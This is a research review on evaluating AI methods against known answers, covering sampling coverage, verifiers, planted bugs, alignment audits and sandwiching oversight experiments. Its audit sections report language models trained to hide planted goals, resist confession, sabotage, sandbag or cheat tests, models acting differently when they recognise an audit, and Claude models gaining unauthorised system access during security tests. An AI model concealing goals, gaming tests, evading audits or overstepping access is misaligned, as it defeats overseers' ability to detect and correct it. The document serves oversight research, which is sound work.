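*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines *coverage*, also called *pass@k*, as the proportion of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is one in a thousand, this chance is about 10% with 100 samples and more than 99.9% with 10,000.

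On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a *reward model* (a model trained to rate answers), and the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%, so the gap between it and the oracle grew from about 42 points to 57. The extra coverage came from problems that the model rarely solved, where a majority vote picks a more common wrong answer.

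A better verifier might still find these rare correct answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged it valid in more than 90% of cases, so most of the answers were not lucky guesses. They also found one problem whose recorded answer was wrong, which is why Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched it in 10,000 attempts.

Some tasks already have a perfect verifier. A proof checker such as Lean can test every candidate proof, so coverage equals the finished system's success rate. Software is less clear. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Brown and colleagues treated the 56% as real performance because tests could identify the successful attempts. But these were the benchmark's own tests, some of which programmers had written to accompany the correct fix. Someone with a new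 bug usually has no such tests, so the 56% is closer to an oracle score. The tests also gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the issues, though excluding these issues made little difference.

### How much real verifiers recover

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) got much closer to the oracle by combining 33 imperfect verifiers. Some were reward models, and others were language models prompted to judge whether an answer was correct. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and it estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, how often they agree depends only on each one's accuracy and on the fraction of answers that are correct. Once a few labelled examples have given a rough estimate of that fraction, the agreement rates for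 all the pairs provide enough equations to solve for each verifier's accuracy.

The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0 |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 0.16 |
| A single leading reward model | 72.7% | 0.18 |
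| Weaver | 87.7% | 0.82 |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 1 |

Weaver recovered most of the headroom without changing the model that wrote the answers. Anyone who had seen only the results for voting and single reward models would have wrongly concluded that most of it could not be recovered.

The 0.82 figure is probably somewhat too high. In a separate comparison, Weaver averaged 84.5% when the researchers set it up with labels for 1% of the data, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The lower score corresponds to a share of 0.69. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping the questions by the proportion of sampled answers that were correct and fitting a separate version of Weaver to each group. Grouping new questions this way would require the answer key, so any benefit would disappear in deployment.

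The ceiling is itself flawed because three of the four tests are multiple-choice. A program guessing at random among ten options would pick the right one at least once in 100 attempts more than 99.99% of the time, so its coverage would be higher than Llama's. Coverage on such tests is therefore a poor measure of what a model can solve, and a small gap from the oracle is better evidence about the verifier than about the model.

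### Coverage as a limit on training

Some researchers use coverage to estimate how much a model could gain from *reinforcement learning*, which makes correct answers more frequent by rewarding them. If this training only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already find by repeated sampling, the trained model's accuracy can't exceed the original model's coverage.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) presents evidence for this view. Across several model families and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models had higher coverage with many attempts. It also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, whereas training a model on a stronger teacher's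 output added new ones.

An example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. Training raises this to 60% for half of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 30% of the problems and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves 50% and the base model more than 99%. Most users would still prefer the trained model, since they see one answer and have no oracle.

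*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. A curriculum controls which problems a model trains on at each stage, which could matter because a model receives no reward for a problem it never solves.

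The answer depends partly on how many samples count as a fair test. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would have perfect coverage with unlimited samples. No training could then take it beyond its base, and the ceiling would rule nothing out. With fewer samples, the ceiling can be wrong. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two. The base model almost certainly would not have solved it in 10,000 samples, so its measured coverage would have wrongly implied that the trained model could not solve it either.

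## Planted errors and hidden goals as a known truth

The oracles in the last two sections used recorded right answers, but faults seldom come with such a record. Nobody knows how many bugs a large program contains, or whether a language model has a bad habit that no test has revealed, so nobody can say what share of these faults a detection method finds. Researchers therefore plant faults deliberately and count how many the method detects. The planted faults are a ground-truth substitute for faults that arise naturally.

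Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that planting bugs in a program could help estimate how many natural bugs it contains. Suppose a team plants 100 bugs, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural bugs. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, the testers have also found 80% of the natural bugs, so the program had 50 and 10 remain. But if natural bugs are half as likely to be found, the testers have found 40% of them, and 60 remain. The test results are the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires other evidence about how planted and natural bugs differ.

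### CriticGPT

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find both natural flaws and flaws that writers had planted to mislead them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

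McAleese and colleagues tried their critics on these bugs and on three kinds of natural error.

| Errors | How the researchers knew about them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Contractors had put them there | Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time |
| Natural bugs in ChatGPT's code | A human rater had already caught them | Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time |
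| Errors in answers rated "flawless" | A second contractor agreed with the critique | Serious problem in 24% of the answers that CriticGPT criticised |
| Wrong solutions to competition problems | The solutions failed a set of tests | No significant help to people choosing the right solution |

A preference rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and 63% means about 1.7 to one. The second row includes only natural bugs that a person had already caught, and these were easier for people to find and less severe. That alone could have shrunk CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers, so the lower rate doesn't show that CriticGPT was worse at natural bugs.

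But training on inserted bugs distorted the critic. It learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among those bugs, and its critiques on natural bugs could be less thorough than those of ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search procedure that produced longer critiques and kept the best. Ordinary ChatGPT had also had much more training than the critic. The critic did better on both inserted and natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer in scale, so at least some of what it learned from inserted bugs helped with natural ones.

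The "flawless" answers are closest to the intended use, because the first reviewer had missed the errors. Most of these answers weren't code. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, they found similarly serious problems in only 6%, compared with 24% with a critique from CriticGPT. This comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised, and a critique may persuade a reader that a small flaw is serious.

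The competition problems are the only case with both natural errors and an objective answer key, and the critics failed on them. The test was hard because McAleese and colleagues had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that looked right, while an early version of the critic wrote only one critique of each. They suspected this difference in computing effort explained the result. They also thought a single critique might be weaker than debate, where the exchange continues.

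Inserted bugs were useful for training as well as testing. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug.

In an experiment by McAleese and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy at detecting tampered code did not limit what critiques could reveal. Saunders and colleagues had earlier asked whether a model that can tell an answer is bad can also explain what is wrong with it, which suggests treating a model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad as a limit on its critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

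### AI code review in daily use

OpenAI later put an AI reviewer into general use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe training it as part of Codex, the company's coding system, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation, while the new reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. That access made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. SWE-agent had improved on the original SWE-bench systems in much the same way.

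False alarms matter more in daily use than they do in a test with planted bugs. A critic that lists many possible problems is more likely to mention the planted one, and McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Trębacz and colleagues instead judge a comment by its expected benefit:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

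Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a correct comment saves an hour, the reviewer should comment whenever the chance of being right is above 23%. If a correct comment saves only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for more reliable comments.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on changes that people had written. These figures aren't comparable to CriticGPT's 63%, which measures how critiques compare with human ones. They are also an imperfect measure of comment quality, because a programmer may act on a harmless but pointless comment or ignore a correct one.

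The figures also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. To study that, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. It found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. As with CriticGPT's natural bugs, the test set contains only problems that somebody had already found. If the reviewer reports something new, a person has to work out whether it is right.

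The earlier experiment correctly suggested that AI reviewers would find real bugs that people miss. It gave little indication of how often programmers would act on the comments, which depended on false alarms and on access to the rest of the project. McAleese and colleagues also wanted critics to help people give better feedback for training new models. They couldn't afford to test whether catching more bugs would improve that feedback, but assumed it would. They warned that the assumption could fail if critics introduced consistent errors of their own.

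### Searching a model for a hidden goal

An *alignment audit* is an investigation of an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a planted objective. They trained a language model to pursue the objective, a form of reward hacking, and then to conceal it. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. This was encouraging, but four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often audits succeed. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

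AI agents can repeat the exercise from scratch as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools examined the model's internal activity or searched its training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the scores may be too high.

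*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either only examples of evasive replies or a stronger method that penalised confessions.

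An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
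| Dictating the start of the model's replies, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Success depended as much on how researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tool. The best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents, but its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Someone who had tested only document-trained models would have greatly overestimated it. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

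Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on the work of Marks and colleagues, so the original game may have been one of the easier kinds. The scoring was also lenient, because every model had something to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Why useful tools did not help the agent

Running the full agent for every small change to a tool would have cost too much, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools with two cheaper proxies. In one, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

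One reason is that the agent made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text but had no helper to write prompts, it never tried the tool. The helper increased success by automatically writing many varied prompts.

Tools could also distract the agent. When the model deferred too readily to users, the agent identified this in 17 of 64 runs without summaries of automated test conversations and in 41 with them. But when the model had a strong concern for animal welfare, the summaries reduced the agent's successes from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

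The third reason is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it is evidence of. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. An interpretability tool correctly detected activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In the second proxy, the judge knew what to look for, which gave the tool a kind of oracle that a real auditor would lack.

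### Features known by construction

That interpretability tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that tries to break a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. The activity at each step is a long list of numbers, *x*, and the autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature, a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most *f* values at zero, and researchers hope the remaining features correspond to recognisable things such as a topic or an intention. They can measure how closely the sum matches *x*, but they can't check whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows a language model's true features.

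Researchers can check whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by testing them on artificial data built from features the researchers chose. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that sparse autoencoders could recover the chosen features from small artificial datasets. Results on practical tasks were less encouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read some property of a text from a model's internal activity. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over probes that used the internal activity directly. The same year, a Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful requests and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

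Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that commonly used artificial datasets were too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their own has more than 16,000 features: some tend to occur together, some form hierarchies, and many have overlapping representations. On this data, sparse autoencoders show several weaknesses already seen in language models, including poor results with probes. A more realistic artificial test might therefore have predicted the disappointments of 2025. But researchers knew about these weaknesses before the benchmark appeared, so reproducing them shows that the data is realistic in those respects, but doesn't show that it can predict new results.

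One type of autoencoder, called Matching Pursuit, matched the activity more closely by exploiting the overlap between the true features, without learning the features themselves. This problem was visible only because the true features were known. In a language model, where they are not known, the closer match would have looked like progress.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks. Alongside 35 ordinary autoencoders, it includes three deliberately damaged ones and a "perfect oracle" built from 4,096 of the true features. A benchmark that doesn't distinguish the oracle from the damaged versions isn't measuring what it should. But the oracle leaves out the other 12,288 features, so an autoencoder that blends several features into one could match the activity more closely than the oracle does.

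*AuditBench* adds a practical test in which the hidden behaviour is known but the features aren't. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any group of models, though they did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in eight of 16 runs with the autoencoder and one without, but in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. Anthropic's earlier agent, by contrast, had relied on interpretability tools to win its game. The agents differed too, but the difference in results is a reason not to rank tools by how well they work on a single planted objective.

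### Audits before release

Developers also use these methods on models they are about to release. For its audit of Claude 4, Anthropic built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. The agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. In Claude 4, it found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a tendency to drift towards spiritual themes in long conversations. But Anthropic could not give a success rate for Claude 4, since nobody knows how many behaviours the agent missed.

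In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's standard audit on five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. A researcher working with an auditing agent identified all three and cleared the two harmless models. The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, and here the researcher made up for what the agent missed.

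How far such audits can be trusted matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the results of its alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive faults that nobody has noticed.

Some serious natural faults have since come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in reports published with earlier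 models.

The audits had found the relevant tendencies but had not settled how dangerous they were. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low, and cites the incidents as the reason for its greater uncertainty.

### Easier, harder or different in kind

The main objection to planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Each model in *AuditBench* had extra training on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

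Planting can also introduce unintended faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their first set of models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they scanned, almost always with models that had received the stronger training against confession. They traced it to an error in the training data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In a game that included harmless models, an auditor could have used such a fault to pick out the altered ones.

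Other evidence suggests that planted cases can be harder to detect than real ones. In the CriticGPT study, people found the inserted bugs harder to spot than natural ones because contractors had designed them to escape notice. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, even the harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic had released, which helped to hide two of the three saboteurs. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, auditors couldn't reliably tell which models had been trained to hide their abilities and which were harmless. The paper also warns that planted cases may be either harder or easier to detect than real ones.

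A natural fault might also differ in kind from a planted one, for instance if the model recognises an audit and behaves well during it. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to do this, and they list that as a limitation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

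Few projects have tried the same detector on both planted and natural faults. Saunders and colleagues did so with critiques of summaries, McAleese and colleagues with CriticGPT, and Anthropic with the agent it built for Claude 4. *AuditBench* and the saboteur test used only planted faults, and OpenAI's figures for its code reviewer come only from natural ones. CriticGPT gives the clearest numerical comparison, but its two preference rates depend on human reviewers who found one set of bugs easier than the other.

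### Natural faults without an answer key

Defenders of planted faults can reply that with natural faults, nobody can count what a method has missed. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across these the following month while preparing files for METR, an outside research organisation, and found a fourth incident among them. Without that work, the first search might have continued to look complete.

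Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this process identified only the same four incidents as serious. The known incidents thus served as a small test of the new search, but they included only what people had already found, just as CriticGPT's natural bugs were all ones that a person had caught.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so they missed 5. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both reviewers to find, which is probably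 true of a goal that a model has learned to conceal.

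## Non-experts supervising a model that experts can grade

In sandwiching experiments, non-experts supervise a model and experts then grade the result, so the right answer comes from the experts rather than from a fault the researchers planted. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy set out the idea in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

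### The proposal

Cotra's main example was medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of writing about illness and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to continue a conversation the way a random internet user would. Someone who knows less medicine than the model has to get the good advice out of it and tell whether they have succeeded.

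In this experiment, researchers would first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts to show what good supervision can achieve. Non-experts would then try to match that result. For example, people who cannot program would supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English would supervise a model that translates between English and French. They could use AI assistants, divide the work among many people, or have the model explain itself in simpler terms. Cotra agreed, in reply to a comment on the post, that the experts should contribute nothing to this second round of training.

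Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some of the necessary knowledge or skill. The model has most of what it needs but doesn't reliably use it as people want. The experts could supervise the model properly, but they only grade the result. In the *inner loop*, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the *outer loop*, researchers revise the supervision technique and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any technique of that kind is good enough, and how often and how badly it fails. The goal is a technique that works the first time, because nobody will be able to correct the supervisors of a model that surpasses every expert.

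These experiments are useful only if their results carry over to models that are better than the best people. Cotra argued that if a technique uses none of the experts' knowledge, and works across several subjects and with supervisors of different abilities, there is no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This is reasonable for a small step, but whether the technique would keep working over larger ones depends on why it worked. If it worked because the non-experts knew some things that the model didn't, it will stop working when the model learns them.

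Cotra also suggested checks for models that are better than every expert. Researchers could train one model on feedback from ordinary people with AI assistance and another on feedback from experts with the same assistance. If the two models behaved alike, expertise would no longer make a difference. For a task like picking stocks, researchers could wait for the actual prices and compare the model with one trained on them.

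One reader of Cotra's post expected the main failure to be work that looks good to the supervisors but isn't. The reader compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know enough law to judge the draft. The reader expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would still get a much better contract, even though businesses have had centuries to solve this problem.

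### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with an assistant of 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used answer keys in place of experts and kept the model *static*, meaning participants could talk to it but not retrain it. They argued that success under this restriction would be nearly as convincing as success without it, since researchers could probably train the model further on the answers people got from it.

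One of the two tests was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. Five people worked on each test, and each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The results below cover four of the five people.

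| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of the four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals with the model recovered 0.40 of the gap between the model's best score and the estimated expert score on MMLU, and 0.37 on QuALITY. These shares are rough because chance could move a score on 100 questions by several points, and the MMLU expert score is a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

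Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per test who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. These people outperformed the model, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, still well below the scores with the model. However, the researchers acknowledge that leaving out such people makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

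Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them discover which ways of questioning the model worked, but it removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is knowing without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use. Accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions, so participants don't seem to have learned much from the feedback after the early questions.

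The model also made people overconfident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but it was right on 81% of those. Cotra's non-experts are supposed to stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well, so these participants would have stopped too early.

### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

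Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had cross-examined the model by asking for separate facts before an answer, testing each option as a true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see if the model would contradict itself. If these methods explained their success, it would be good news for oversight, since people could use them on a model that knows more than they do.

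Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Transcripts from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. It fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. It doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard.

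A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose people know the answer to a proportion *k* of the questions and guess among four options on the others. An unassisted score of 57.2% then implies that *k* is about 0.43. If the model is right with probability *m*, whether or not the person knows the answer, someone who follows the strategy scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

With the model's simple-prompt accuracy of 57.2%, this comes to 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the assumptions are crude and the model did better with other prompts. Still, the participants could have achieved the whole MMLU gain without detecting any of the model's mistakes.

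Subtracting *m* gives the team's lead over the model, *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* at 0.43, the lead is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points when it is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point at 99%. In practice the lead would probably shrink faster, because a stronger model is likely to learn what ordinary people know before it learns the rest. On questions where people know nothing, the team has no lead. A technique like this passes a sandwiching test and then fails on the models that the test is meant to represent.

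On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy. They point out that the strategy would have been little use there, because nobody could know the answers in advance or read the whole story in the time allowed. Skimming must have helped somewhat, since people alone scored 48.6% where guessing would give 25%. But the same formula predicts only 72% for people with the model, about five points below their actual score. Participants said they had asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the story. This lets people check an answer they could not have produced, so the QuALITY result is the better evidence for oversight, though the method needs a text that both sides can trust.

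### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help little. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants read advice based on the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues, and then questioned the model as they liked.

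Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025). They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both options before they started, which amounts to a one-turn debate. That half scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, while the other half scored 69%, which was significantly worse than the model's.

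The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer when the participant asked, but in 40 the participant either got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it had said. However, participants scored 71% overall, so they also got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Language models that tried to correct themselves without an answer key had the same problem.

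The arguments for both options made people more accurate when the model was wrong. They also made people less willing to follow the model in general, which may be why the overall benefit was not significant. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of the wrong answers, so the finding needs replicating.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group scored 73% and the other scored 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

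Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. That is good evidence only if the person would probably recognise a contradiction, and someone with no legal training who has spent 20 minutes reading about hearsay probably would not.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple techniques and two-option questions, and write that the null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. The results might have been different with expert judges or easier material. But their experiments show that Bowman and colleagues' success depends on the questions and the people. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new technique with simply accepting the model's answer, a baseline that is missing when the technique is compared only with unassisted people.

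### When the model is better than its supervisors

A meta-analysis of people working with AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), as Recchia and colleagues summarise it, points the same way. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as is always the case when people oversee superhuman systems. On average, the combination did worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction, so the older results may partly reflect older systems.

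*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to several leading language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. With the models, they beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. This was a great success by the usual standard, which compares people with and without the technique. But the models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492, while novices using them scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422.

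The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But some participants had found these questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them. Those who deferred more tended to score higher, so deferring is sensible for a novice who wants a right answer, but it is useless for finding a model's errors.

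### Help that leaves room for disagreement

A person can improve on a model that is better than they are only if they are right on some of the questions it gets wrong and somebody can tell which ones. Research from 2025 and 2026 measures both conditions.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people doing a Google DeepMind task that involved checking facts in AI output. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence also gave better results than using either alone.

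This resembles the use of quotations on QuALITY, where people could examine the evidence themselves. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also examined evidence, but only after reading GPT-4's answer, and they became more attached to that answer. Perhaps evidence helps most when people haven't yet seen the model's answer.

The gains were harder to find on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on tests of knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably.

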